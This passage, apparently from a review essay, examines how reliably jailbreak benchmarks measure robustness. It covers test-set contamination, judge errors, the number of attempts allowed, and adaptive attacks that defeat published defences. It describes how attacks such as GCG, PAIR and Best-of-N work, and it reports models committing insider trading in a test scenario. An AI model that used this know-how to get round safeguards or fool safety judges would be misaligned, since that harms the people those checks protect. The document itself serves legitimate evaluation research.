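The effect of pretraining on test prompts is hard to predict because the prompts appear in different kinds of text. An article that lists AdvBench requests as things a chatbot should refuse might make refusal more likely, while the successful jailbreaks in the JailbreakBench archive might make it less likely.

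The effect of early exposure to test questions may also fade. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, put five copies of some mathematics and coding test questions near the start of a 25-billion-token training run. Scores jumped, but the advantage shrank during further training and could be close to zero by the end. The models were small, and a general tendency to refuse may last longer than a specific answer, so the result is only a rough guide to how early exposure affects jailbreak tests.

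With attacks, it matters what the researchers tune. GCG searches for a new suffix for each request, which is simply how it works. The bias comes from trying several versions of an attack on the same requests and reporting the best one. Suppose ten versions all have a true ASR of 50%. On 50 requests the standard error is about 7 percentage points, and the best of ten independent results is on average about 1.54 standard errors too high:

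$$50\% + 1.54 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{50}} \approx 61\%$$

Real versions of an attack tend to fail on the same requests, so the bias would usually be smaller. Researchers can avoid it by using the 100 HarmBench development requests to choose a version and the other 410 to score it. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) took a similar precaution with models in *Jailbreak Distillation*. They selected attack prompts using four models and scored them on 13 others, although all the prompts started from HarmBench requests.

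### Comparing old requests with new ones

The basic test for exposure is to write new requests that match the public ones in topic and difficulty, then compare the two:

$$\text{gap} = \text{ASR}_{\text{new}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{public}}$$

If a model has learnt to refuse the public requests specifically, its ASR should be higher on the new ones. The test needs no access to the training data, so it also works on commercial models.

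The hard part is making the new requests as difficult as the public ones. Suppose a team tests two models on 100 public requests and 100 new ones. Model A finished training after the public list came out, while Model B finished before and so can't have learnt from the list.

| Model | ASR on public requests | ASR on new requests | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 16% | 12 points |
| B | 20% | 31% | 11 points |

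Model B has almost the same gap as model A, so the new requests are probably just harder to recognise as harmful. That leaves only one of model A's 12 points for exposure to explain. If model B had scored 20% on both lists, exposure would be a much better explanation for model A's gap.

Even then, 100 requests per list would be too few, because the 95% margin of error on the difference between the two gaps is about 14 points. The team would need a few hundred per list.

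Nobody seems to have published a test like this for the legacy sets. ASR jumped when Golchin and Wetter reworded the requests, but their experiment can't serve as such a test because the rewording also disguised the harm.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) made a comparison of this kind without matching the prompts. It tested ten guardrail models, which screen prompts for harmful content. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B classified 91.0% of 1,300 public prompts correctly, but only 33.8% of 145 new ones. Young suggests that contaminated training data may be the cause, but accepts that the results can't prove it.

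A strong rival explanation to memorisation is that the new prompts are harder to recognise as harmful. One public prompt asks outright for a script that hijacks computers to mine cryptocurrency. In one new prompt, someone who claims to work for a vendor asks how to get into the company's vendor database. A guardrail could easily catch the first request and miss the second without having memorised the first.

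The public prompts also included 500 harmless ones, while the new prompts included only ten. This difference strongly affects the accuracy of a guardrail like Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B, which lets almost everything through and so does well on harmless prompts. Its accuracy was 26 points lower on the new prompts. But Young's totals imply that it caught 21% to 22% of the harmful public prompts and 19% to 27% of the harmful new ones, so it may not have done any worse on harmful prompts. The same calculation for Qwen3Guard-8B still leaves a large drop in the share of harmful prompts caught, from about 90% to between 29% and 36%.

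Young's results also give some evidence that contamination isn't the main cause. The guardrails misclassified more than half of the prompts from two public jailbreak collections, at least one of which dates from 2022 and 2023. Guardrails can evidently miss prompts that have been public for years.

*GuardNet* (2026) has a similar problem, because the result it treats as evidence of memorisation has another possible explanation. It describes a detector that got a perfect score on a test that overlapped with public data and zero on prompts from JailbreakBench. Those prompts are plain requests with no attack wrapped around them, so a detector that looks for the wording of attacks could miss them all.

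### Overlap in open training data

Where training data are public, researchers can search them for test prompts. The most useful figures come from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open models. The team looked for runs of eight tokens that a test prompt shared with a training prompt. A test prompt counted as overlapping if such runs covered more than half of its tokens. The larger overlaps included:

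| Training dataset | Test set | Share of test prompts that overlap |
|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | HarmBench | 6.3% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | HarmBench | 9.4% |
| WildGuardMix | Do-Anything-Now | 39.7% |
| WildChat (GPT-4 conversations) | Do-Anything-Now | 54.0% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Do-Anything-Now | 90.3% |

HarmBench is the only legacy set on the list, and its overlaps are modest. The Do-Anything-Now prompts are role-play jailbreaks that users shared online, so it is unsurprising that they appear in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, which collect real conversations. The list includes only overlaps above 5%, so other datasets may also contain a few HarmBench requests.

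The Tulu 3 team removed the overlapping prompts from three of these datasets, released the cleaned versions, and didn't use LMSYS-Chat-1M. Anyone who uses the original versions still trains on the HarmBench requests.

*Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) found very little overlap between AdvBench and safety text that the researchers had collected from public sources. They checked the text against three refusal tests. It contained two of the 520 AdvBench requests and three of 200 from XSTest, but 196 of 1,000 from BeaverTails, which was also one of their sources. The check did not cover the separate data used to train their models to refuse.

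The clearest case of training on the legacy sets is *TAP* (2026), a paper on diffusion language models that is unrelated to the attack of the same name. Its training prompts include 509 AdvBench requests, 90 of the 100 from JailbreakBench, 256 from HarmBench and about 2,000 paraphrases. HarmBench has only 100 development requests, so at least 156 of the 256 are requests that its makers had asked people not to tune on.

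*TAP* disclosed this and tested the model on 144 other HarmBench requests. Only two of those had a near-duplicate in the training data, and another two overlapped strongly with it. But the paper acknowledges that the model may still have benefited from patterns common to HarmBench requests. The model's score on the 144 is therefore better evidence about HarmBench-style requests than about harmful requests in general, and a low ASR on AdvBench would mean very little.

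Other teams have reported cleaner data. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), on a small Portuguese-language model, found no overlap between the model's training data and its safety tests. *HARC* (2026), which proposes a defence, found no test prompts in its training data. One rival method in that paper used data on the same topics as the tests, but with no exact matches.

A search for exact matches can miss many paraphrased or translated test questions. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a search that also covered these, with a language model judging the likeliest matches. The developers removed 20,671 training samples, which matched 6.0% of the questions in 30 benchmarks. The 6.0% is for all 30 benchmarks combined, so it isn't an estimate for jailbreak tests.

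Cleaning training data can also fail. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), a paper on a guardrail model, reports that 21.3% of a safety dataset called Aegis-2.0 still overlapped with the model's training data after an attempt to remove it. The paper's scan couldn't detect translated copies.

### A defence trained on the target answers

A defence can also get an unfair advantage without training on the test requests. The best-known example is R2D2, which the HarmBench team built in 2024. During training, the team repeatedly ran GCG against the model and taught it to refuse the resulting prompts and avoid GCG's target answers.

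GCG had an ASR of only 5.9% on R2D2, compared with 31.8% on Llama 2 7B. According to Beyer and colleagues, R2D2 was also fairly resistant to AutoDAN, which aims for the same kind of "Sure, here is" answer. But it remained vulnerable to PAIR, which relies much less on a fixed answer. Beyer and colleagues describe this as data leakage, because R2D2 had been trained on the answers that the attacks try to produce.

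The target answers seem a better explanation than a lack of practice with prompts like PAIR's. R2D2 trained against GCG's strings of odd tokens, and PAIR writes ordinary sentences, but AutoDAN also writes readable prompts and R2D2 resisted those. A more direct test would be to run GCG on R2D2 again with different target answers. If the ASR rose sharply, the leak would probably explain the original result.

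Either way, a paper that tested R2D2 only with GCG and AutoDAN would have made it look much safer than it was.

### Failures around a published prompt

All of these examples assume that familiarity makes a model look safer, but Aithos' blog post *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data* argues that it can also make a model look less safe. Aithos took a test prompt from November 2023 that gives a model the chance to commit insider trading. It wrote 200 new versions, from much shorter to much longer than the original, and ran each one 100 times on several models.

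Qwen 3 broke the rules in about 31% of runs with the original prompt, but almost never with much shorter versions and rarely with much longer ones. Llama 3.3 failed in over 85% of runs with the original and hardly ever with the much shorter versions. Claude Sonnet 4 never failed. Aithos suggests that Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3 may have developed a blind spot because the published prompt was in their training data.

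The experiment doesn't establish this. Claude Haiku 3 also failed more often around the original wording, and Aithos says that this model should not have had access to the prompt. Aithos explains the older models' results by saying that the original wording happens to bring out bad behaviour. The same could be true of Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3. Researchers tend to publish prompts that worked, so most rewordings of a published prompt will probably work less well.

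Length is another problem, because the original scenario puts the model under pressure and a much shorter version has less room to do so. Qwen 3 failed about as often on versions of similar length as on the original, so the exact wording can't have mattered much.

Running each version 100 times measures its failure rate fairly precisely, but the study still has only one published prompt. Ranking the original among the 100 versions of similar length would be more informative. If the original were nothing special, it would have only about a 1% chance of ranking worst. Repeating this for dozens of published prompts, on models from before and after publication, would show whether publication made a difference.

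### Likely exposure and proven exposure

Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) show in *Chasing Shadows* that leaks of test data into training are suspected more often than proven. They reviewed 72 papers on language models and security from 2023 and 2024, many of them about finding flaws in software. They judged that test data had leaked into training in 15 papers and partly leaked in another five. They considered a leak likely in 27 more, for example because the test data had been online before the model's training ended. By that standard, almost every current model has probably been exposed to all four legacy sets.

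Testing a model for signs that it has trained on a prompt doesn't help much. The usual methods check whether the model predicts the prompt unusually well. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) cites evaluations showing that this signal can be weak in modern models. It may be weaker still for AdvBench, whose short, formulaic requests are easy to predict even without training on them.

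Researchers can measure how much exposure would matter. They could train an open model to refuse a random half of the AdvBench requests, then attack it using both halves. Random selection would make the halves about equally difficult, so a lower ASR on the trained half would be due to exposure. Because AdvBench contains so many near-duplicates, they would have to keep similar requests in the same half, or the training would also lower the ASR on the other half. The result would give a rough idea of how much exposure could lower a commercial model's ASR, but would not show whether it had.

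## How far can reported robustness gains be trusted?

Small gains on the old prompt sets deserve little trust. If a paper reports that a defence cut an attack's success rate from 57% to 50%, the seven-point drop could be due to chance, to a judge that misclassifies the defended model's answers, or to differences in how the team ran the two tests. Large gains are less likely to be due to chance, but many have disappeared when other researchers designed an attack specifically for the defence. Newer prompts would solve only some of these problems.

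### Sampling error

Suppose the team tested the undefended model on 520 requests and the defended model on another 520, with no two requests alike. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates and *n* is the number of requests per model, the standard error of the difference is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

The standard error of the difference between 57% and 50% is about 3.1 percentage points. The seven-point gap is 2.3 standard errors, which is above the usual significance threshold of 1.96.

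But the many near-duplicates in AdvBench make the effective sample size smaller than 520. If the 520 requests were equivalent to only 100 distinct ones, the standard error would be 7.0 points and the gap would be only 1.0 standard errors. A defence that did nothing would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about a third of the time.

| Distinct requests per model | Standard error | Size of a seven-point gap |
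|---|---|---|
| 50 (a common AdvBench subset) | 10.0 points | 0.7 standard errors |
| 100 | 7.0 points | 1.0 |
| 207 (AdvBench without close copies) | 4.9 points | 1.4 |
| 520 | 3.1 points | 2.3 |

A team would need about 800 distinct requests per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of seven points this way. None of the legacy sets has that many.

In practice, most teams run both models on the same requests, which helps. The noise then comes only from requests where the two results differ. If a share *b* of attacks succeed only without the defence and a share *c* succeed only with it, the standard error is

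$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{b + c - (b-c)^2}{n}}$$

The same fall in attack success, from 57% to 50% on 100 distinct requests, can have very different standard errors. If the defence stops eight attacks that used to work and lets through one that used to fail, the standard error is 2.9 points and the fall is 2.4 standard errors. If it stops 22 and lets through 15, the standard error is 6.0 points and the fall is only 1.2 standard errors. Readers can tell these cases apart only if the researchers publish the result for each request, or at least the numbers of attacks newly stopped and newly let through.

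Beyer and colleagues note that few papers in this field report any uncertainty. They add that even a correct error bar understates the uncertainty, because it covers only new requests of the same kind as those in the benchmark. Real attackers may ask for quite different things.

### Two judges, two answers

Even a team that tests plenty of requests has to decide which answers were harmful. Beyer and colleagues compared two popular judges, the HarmBench classifier and a small model trained to give StrongREJECT scores, on 5.27 million responses. The responses came from ten attacks on 25 models, using the same 300 HarmBench requests throughout.

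The HarmBench judge counted more successes, as expected given StrongREJECT's stricter definition of success. The gap between the judges reached 25 percentage points for some attacks and 24 for some models, but was much smaller for others. It varied a lot even among four models that all derive from Mistral 7B. A constant gap would do little harm because it would affect every method equally, but with a gap this variable, a seven-point improvement could easily appear with one judge and vanish with the other. The group had no human labels for these responses, so the comparison doesn't show which judge was more accurate.

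Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, explain how a judge can create a difference out of nothing. Let *α* be the true success rate, TPR the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and FPR the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. On average, the reported rate is

$$\text{ASR} = \text{TPR} \times \alpha + \text{FPR} \times (1 - \alpha)$$

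In their example, attacks on two systems both succeed 50% of the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly. But the reported success rates are 46% for the first system and 60% for the second, because the judge makes different errors on each. It catches 76% of harmful answers from the first system and wrongly flags 16% of harmless ones, compared with 90% and 30% for the second. A team that checked only the judge's overall accuracy would miss this difference.

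Defences can easily cause this kind of error because they change how a model writes. One well-known defence, circuit breakers, trains a model to produce garbled text when it starts to say something harmful. Beyer and colleagues cite evidence that judges wrongly flag more answers from such models, which would make the defence look worse than it is. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an error in the other direction. If a defence uses a filter similar to the judge, it removes the answers the judge would have flagged and keeps the harmful ones the judge would have missed, so its score could be nearly perfect even if it fails often.

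A comparison of two commercial models shows how much the judge can matter in practice. Guan and colleagues at OpenAI had tested the company's o1 model and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the 313 StrongREJECT requests. Beyer and colleagues read the results off a chart and calculated whether the difference was significant:

| How the answers were scored | o1, safe answers | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, safe answers | p-value |
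|---|---|---|---|
| Automated judge | 87.5% | 78.9% | 0.004 |
| Human labels | 92% | 90% | 0.38 |

With the automated judge, o1 was clearly safer, by nine points, but with human labels the two models were about level, two points apart. Beyer and colleagues accept the original paper's overall conclusion because OpenAI also had larger private tests. Their calculation treats the two sets of answers as independent, although both models got the same requests. A paired test might have given smaller p-values, but it wouldn't have changed the size of the difference.

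### Judges under attack

Developers usually check a judge on ordinary answers, but attacks can make models write strangely. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), from a group that includes Beyer's co-author Leo Schwinn, tests judges on answers that attacks produced. The researchers ran five attacks on four open models with 100 HarmBench requests. People then labelled 6,642 of the answers for harm, with the researchers doing about a third and workers hired through Labelbox doing the rest.

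Four widely used judges did little better than guessing. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the HarmBench judge was right about 45% of the time for plain requests to Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for those to Gemma 27B. Changing the threshold at which a judge called an answer harmful didn't solve the problem. Combining the judges didn't help either, because they tended to make the same mistakes, and on some requests they agreed almost unanimously on the wrong verdict.

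These accuracy figures cover only answers that the StrongREJECT judge had already flagged as harmful, because people labelled no others. This left out the plain refusals that any judge should recognise, so the remaining cases were difficult ones, and it doesn't follow that judges get half of all answers wrong. But these cases decide an ASR, since an attack gets credit only for flagged answers. People considered only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged answers (22%) harmful.

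The errors also changed which attack looked best. The Best-of-N attack sends up to 10,000 slightly altered copies of a request and keeps the answer a judge rates most harmful. It had the highest reported ASR in one comparison, but dropped to last place when the researchers multiplied each attack's ASR by the share of its flagged answers that people had also called harmful.

That correction is probably too harsh on attacks that produce several flagged answers to the same request. If each flagged answer has a 22% chance of being harmful, a request with one flagged answer has a 22% chance of a real success. With five flagged answers, the chance of at least one real success would be

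$$1 - (1 - 0.22)^5 \approx 71\%$$

if the errors were independent. They aren't fully independent, because a request that confuses a judge once will often do so again. The paper does recommend collecting several flagged answers per request before calling an attack a success.

*JailMeter* (2026) is more encouraging about judges. It reports that its judge, which looks for specific evidence in an answer before deciding, was right on 97.27% of 330 human-labelled answers. None of the 330 was a refusal, so easy cases of that kind could not have inflated the score. But the test set was the project's own, and a judge needs to be checked again on each new attack and defence. Beyer and colleagues suggest that researchers read about 100 answers by hand, which is little work compared with running the attacks.

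### What counts as success

Even an error-free judge needs a definition of success, and the choice of definition can change an ASR by far more than seven points. For each request, *GuidedBench*, by Huang and colleagues, gives the judge a checklist of about four things that a useful answer would include, such as a particular tool or a necessary step. An answer's score is the share of the items it contains, and an attack's score is the average over all requests.

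Other evaluations had reported success rates above 90% for some of the ten attacks that Huang and colleagues tested. On *GuidedBench*, the most successful of the ten averaged 29.45% across models, and its highest rate on any one model was 42.36%.

These numbers aren't directly comparable with an ordinary ASR. Suppose every answer contains two of the four items on its checklist. The *GuidedBench* score would be 50%, while a yes-or-no judge might count every answer as a success. The drop from 90% to 30% therefore reflects new questions, a different way of counting, and fewer mistakes by the judge.

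An appendix makes it possible to separate the questions from the scoring. Huang and colleagues scored the same answers to the same questions in four ways, and the same model, DeepSeek-V3, followed all four sets of instructions:

| Attack | *GuidedBench* checklist | StrongREJECT instructions | HarmBench instructions | PAIR instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 30.1% | 73.1% | 68.0% | 30.3% |
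| SCAV | 27.6% | 88.2% | 80.8% | 52.9% |
| GPTFuzzer | 20.0% | 35.9% | 47.7% | 26.1% |
| PAIR | 14.6% | 57.2% | 29.9% | 15.3% |
| DRA | 13.2% | 39.5% | 47.1% | 25.6% |
| GCG | 10.8% | 26.3% | 31.3% | 14.6% |
| DeepInception | 10.2% | 35.9% | 24.1% | 10.8% |
| TAP | 8.4% | 36.5% | 12.6% | 11.9% |
| MultiJail | 4.8% | 21.3% | 26.0% | 13.0% |
| FSJ | 0.8% | 10.7% | 36.3% | 21.0% |

For SCAV, an attack that alters a model's internal activity, the score ranges from 27.6% to 88.2% depending only on the instructions. The questions are the same in every column, so old prompts can't explain the difference.

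The checklist also seems to prevent some clear mistakes. Huang and colleagues used a language model to identify several kinds of failed attacks, including answers that only rephrased the request. With the HarmBench instructions, the judge counted 64% of these rephrased requests as successes, compared with 5% when using the checklist. Scores from different judge models also varied at least 76% less with the checklist than with the other instructions, so they were more consistent, though not necessarily more accurate.

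An attack can get past a model's refusal training and still score low on a checklist. When Huang and colleagues added the checklist items to the questions, AutoDAN's score rose from 30.1% to 83.8% and SCAV's from 27.6% to 81.5%. Apparently, the models would have given many of the missing details if asked. Using the original 30% as an estimate of the danger would therefore have understated it.

### Unequal attempts and small technical choices

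Comparisons between methods can also be unfair when one method gets more attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison in which an attack called Generation Exploitation beat GCG by 89% to 31% on Llama 2 13B. Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. It tried 49 settings with eight answers each, and counted a success if the best of the 392 answers was harmful. GCG spent 500 steps improving its prompt but got only one answer.

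With 392 attempts, even an attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once, so the comparison doesn't show that Generation Exploitation was the better method.

Chouldechova and colleagues tested a version of this explanation. They sent each of 160 requests from another large study to Llama 2 7B 50 times, with no jailbreak and a very high randomness setting. The judge flagged at least one answer as harmful for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in the earlier study scored 88% on the same model, also with about 50 attempts. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point difference means little. Very random settings also produce some incoherent text, which may have led the judge to flag a few harmless answers. Still, a new attack that gets 50 attempts should have to outperform the plain request sent 50 times.

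Extra attempts also increase the effect of judge errors. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 200, and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one of 392 harmless answers is

$$1 - 0.995^{392} \approx 86\%$$

A judge with an apparently excellent error rate could therefore report a high ASR for an attack that never worked.

Technical details that papers often leave out can matter as well. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on Llama 3.1 8B with 100 HarmBench requests and made small changes that another team might reasonably have made:

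| Change | ASR |
|---|---|
| None (reference version) | 77% |
| Default chat format from the Hugging Face software library | 85% |
| Less strict filter on which tokens GCG may use | 78% |
| Characters outside the basic English set allowed | 73% |
| Compressed version of the model | 71% |
| No system message | 47% |

With only 100 requests, some of the smaller differences are probably noise, but the drop without a system message is too large to be. On the older Llama 2 7B, failing to account for one whitespace token reduced the ASR from 91% to 63%. A team that copies its baseline from another paper can't easily tell whether a seven-point gain comes from its defence or from a detail like this.

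Teams should also report how often the defended model refuses harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero. Beyer and colleagues say that many defence papers check whether the model can still do other tasks, but not whether it refuses too often.

### Attacks designed for the defence

The problems so far can make a defence look better or worse than it is. Using an attack that takes no account of the defence almost always makes it look better. For a given model and set of requests, let ASR(*a*) be the success rate of attack *a*. A defender needs to know the rate for the strongest attack that a real opponent could use, and any test gives only a lower limit for that:

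$$\text{ASR}(\text{tested attack}) \le \max_a \text{ASR}(a)$$

A defence can reduce the left side without changing the right. An adaptive attack, which is designed or tuned against the particular defence, is meant to narrow the gap between them.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, choosing a suitable attack for each and giving it a large computing budget. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks reached rates above 90% against most of the defences. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand, so judge errors can't explain the result.

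The group tested the jailbreak defences with HarmBench requests, so an old prompt set could expose the failures once the attack was strong enough. Running the same weak attacks with a prompt set from 2026 could easily have failed to refute the original claims.

The 12 results don't show how much computing it takes to break these defences, because the group deliberately set no tight limit on it. A defence that forces an attacker to spend a day of GPU time might still stop casual misuse. But most of the papers had claimed that their defence worked, not that it increased the computing an attack needs. The group also says that its figures can't be used to rank the 12 defences, since the tests differed.

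Research on image classifiers had the same problem. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten et al., 2025) reports that later tests showed most of the proposed defences were flawed, and that the attack that broke them often already existed when the defence came out. Researchers eventually developed simple checks for bad evaluations. One was to let the attacker change the image without limit. The attack should then always succeed, because the attacker can replace the image with a different one, so a failure meant the test was flawed.

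That check doesn't work well for language models, because jailbreakers can already write whatever they like and automated attacks still often fail, even on models with no added defence. Skilled people do better. When an automated attack fails, it is therefore hard to tell whether the defence is strong or the attack is poor.

### Has progress become harder to measure?

Rando and colleagues go further, stating in the full title of their 2026 ICML paper that adversarial machine learning for language models "is not making any progress". They argue that the problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate than they were for image classifiers.

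For image classifiers, researchers agreed on a limited problem in which the attacker could change each pixel by up to a small fixed amount and won if the classifier gave the wrong label. Real attackers don't obey that limit, but a classifier that failed under it was not robust, and researchers could compare results. Jailbreak research has no similar agreed problem. Attackers can use any text, there is no formal definition of a harmful answer, and companies change their models without announcing it, so a test may be impossible to repeat a month later.

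Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may really be harder to jailbreak with typical attacks. They think there has been hardly any progress against the strongest attacks, since most models still give harmful answers when somebody tries hard enough. Cutting typical success rates helps a lot if the worry is thousands of people casually asking for help with fraud, but one determined person who wants to make a weapon needs only a single successful attack.

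The paper's argument doesn't fully support its title. If researchers can't measure progress reliably, they can't show whether it is happening. The case studies are good evidence of poor measurement, but the best evidence that defences had failed is the work by Nasr and colleagues. The two papers aren't fully independent, because Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr co-wrote both.

### What new prompts would fix

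Most of these faults would survive a change of prompt set:

| Fault | Would new prompts fix it? |
|---|---|
| Near-copies that shrink the real sample | Yes, if the makers remove duplicates |
| Too few requests | Only if the new set is larger |
| Training on the test requests | Yes, until developers train on the new ones |
| Judge errors | Partly, if the requests are easier to judge |
| Different definitions of success | No |
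| Unequal numbers of attempts | No |
| Technical differences between tests | No |
| No adaptive attack | No |
| Too many refusals of harmless requests | Only if the set includes harmless requests |

The entry for judge errors rests on another result from *A Coin Flip for Safety*. The researchers raised the judges' average accuracy from below 60% to 70% by keeping only the 41 of the original 100 requests that judges handled best. Some of that improvement is automatic, because they used the same data to choose the requests and to measure accuracy. Even 70% accuracy on hard cases is too low to support a claim about a seven-point difference.

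New requests can also be flawed. The 160 requests that Chouldechova and colleagues borrowed were new in the earlier study, whose team wrote ten for each of 16 categories in companies' usage policies. Yet models answered between 31% and 52% of them without any jailbreak. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues thought that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests on political activities.

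A seven-point gain on AdvBench is weak evidence, mainly because it is small and the set has so many duplicates. A drop in attack success from 90% to 2% is far too big for duplicates to explain. The main doubt about a drop that large is whether anyone has tried an attack designed for that defence, and the age of the prompts matters little in either case.

### Do rankings survive bad benchmarks?

The best defence of the old sets is that researchers don't need exact scores to choose the better method, as long as a flawed test still ranks methods correctly. Beyer and colleagues raise this objection to their own paper. They cite a 2024 study by Salaudeen and Hardt, which found that improvements in the design of image models often carry over from one dataset to another. They also note that image generation improved rapidly while researchers were criticizing the metrics it relied on.

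Other work on images supports the argument. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) retested image classifiers on newly collected pictures. In one version of the new test, the 13 best models all scored lower than before, but none moved more than one place in the ranking.

Even for images, the argument weakens as scores approach the maximum. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) compares models' accuracy on the original ImageNet labels with their accuracy on corrected ones. The two were closely related among the weaker half of the models, but less so among the better ones. Some models matched the corrected labels more often than the original labels did. If the same applies to jailbreak tests, rankings on old benchmarks are least reliable among recent models, most of which refuse nearly everything on AdvBench.

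Judge errors don't necessarily upset a ranking. If a judge has the same TPR and FPR for every method, the formula from Chouldechova and colleagues gives

$$\text{reported difference} = (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}) \times \text{true difference}$$

A judge that catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 30% of harmless ones, whichever method is being tested, would shrink a true gap of seven points to 4.2 but keep the methods in the same order. The ranking can change when error rates vary between methods, as they did in the tests of judges.

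The *GuidedBench* comparison gives an idea of how often this happens. Huang and colleagues say the language-model judges ranked the attacks in broadly similar ways, and AutoDAN and SCAV do take the top two places in all four columns. The order below them is much less stable. Of the 45 possible pairs among the ten attacks, 15 change order between the StrongREJECT and HarmBench instructions. PAIR is 21 points ahead of GPTFuzzer under one set of instructions and 18 points behind it under the other.

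The argument has a more serious problem when it comes to defences. Nobody chose the new ImageNet pictures to defeat one particular classifier, so every model faced the same test. A jailbreaker can study a defence and pick whatever works best against it. Suppose two defences face three attacks:

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 5% | 10% | 90% | 90% |
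| Defence B | 30% | 35% | 40% | 40% |

A paper that used only attacks 1 and 2 would rank defence A first, even though an attacker free to choose the attack would find it much easier to beat. More or better requests, or a perfect judge, wouldn't correct the ranking, because the paper would still leave out the attack that such an attacker would use. Similarly, R2D2 resisted GCG and AutoDAN much better than it resisted PAIR.

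The comparison with image generation has a similar weakness. Anyone can see that a generated picture is better than last year's, regardless of its score, but a weak defence can look exactly like a strong one until someone seriously tries to break it. Rankings on the old benchmarks are therefore more useful for attacks than for defences, because researchers can check that an attack worked by reading the model's answers.

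## Which changes to publishing would lead researchers to use newer tests?

Researchers would probably move to newer prompt sets fastest if reviewers accepted papers without AdvBench results and if older attacks were very easy to rerun on a new set. There is hardly any direct evidence on either change. By late 2026, conferences had mostly adopted other reforms, such as giving credit for criticism of benchmarks and asking authors to share their code. Those reforms give researchers little reason to test a new attack or defence on different prompts.

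### A higher bar for attack papers

At ICLR 2025, Rando argued that most new jailbreak papers are not worth writing. He considers the early work valuable because it showed that refusal training fails when people manipulate the input, and because methods such as GCG then made it possible to exploit this at scale. Most papers since then have raised the attack success rate on a known weakness by a few points. Rando notes that researchers testing a model's robustness still run the original GCG rather than its slightly better successors.

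He contrasts this with research on buffer overflows, attacks that write more data into a program's memory than the program set aside for it. After an influential early paper, the work that mattered introduced a fundamentally new way to exploit the flaw or a defence against it, and academics did not write hundreds more papers about minor variations.

The version of the post on ICLR's blog site lists what a jailbreak paper at a main conference should do:

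- break a model or defence that people claim is robust, using requests that the relevant policy forbids
- avoid reworking known weaknesses, for example with another fictional scenario or another encoding
- explore new threats in new kinds of system, such as agents or models that accept images

None of this concerns the age of a prompt set, so it would affect benchmarks indirectly. A team that breaks a supposedly robust defence doesn't need to show that its attack beats ten older ones by five points, so it has less need for AdvBench. Requiring researchers to use requests that the policy forbids would also rule out some old requests, including those in JailbreakBench that models answer without any attack.

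Rando also records the reply that people are biased about the impact of their own work, so reviewers should help judge it. He calls this a great point and suggests that researchers consult colleagues and outside reviewers while they are still planning a project. Another reply is that incremental work brings people into the field and builds knowledge that may lead to a breakthrough. He largely agrees, but thinks the same people could achieve more on other problems. A third is that models are becoming more robust. He answers that most of the progress comes from the complexity of closed commercial systems, and that people have broken all of them in some way.

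Leaving more to reviewers' judgement may not change much, because complaints about novelty are already linked to low scores at ICLR more strongly than any other kind of complaint. There is also little sign that authors took Rando's advice. *Jailbreak Foundry* rebuilt 30 attacks, 15 of them from papers dated June 2025 or later. It classifies ten of those 15 as either putting the request inside a story or role, or disguising it and having the model reconstruct it. Those are close to the approaches Rando said the field already understood. The 30 attacks are not a random sample, though, and some of the ten may contain a new idea.

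A stricter novelty test would also discourage useful work. Someone has to check whether an attack from 2024 still works on a model from 2026, even though doing so will rarely uncover a new vulnerability.

### Instructions to reviewers

A conference could change its instructions to reviewers without changing its view of what makes a good paper. Three possible rules bear directly on the old prompt sets:

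| Rule | Whose behaviour it could change | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Authors say what their prompt set measures and why they chose it | Authors who copy the set from earlier papers | Stock sentences that nobody reads |
| Reviewers accept a reasoned refusal to run an old set | Authors who add AdvBench in case a reviewer wants it | Harder comparison with older papers |
| Authors who use an old set add a new or held-out one | Authors whose method works only on familiar requests | Writing and running the extra requests |

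A rule requiring papers to justify their use of an old benchmark would probably achieve the least. *For Research Purpose Only* already explains why it uses AdvBench, so it would satisfy the rule without any change.

Letting authors decline to test on AdvBench is more promising, because it removes a reason to use it. This would work only if authors knew about the policy and trusted it before they ran their experiments. NeurIPS (2026) already has a similar policy for the checklist that authors fill in, telling reviewers in its Evaluations & Datasets track that a "no" is typically not grounds for rejection.

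Requiring a second set of requests would give readers the most information. Suppose a defence cuts an attack's success rate from 60% to 20% on AdvBench, but only from 62% to 50% on new requests. The attack works about equally well on both sets without the defence, so the new requests are not simply easier to jailbreak. The smaller drop suggests that the defence depends on something particular to AdvBench, which readers could not tell from the AdvBench results alone.

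But if every team wrote its own new requests, nobody could compare the results. A conference could avoid this by having one group write a held-out set each year for everybody to use, but it would have to find people willing to do the work.

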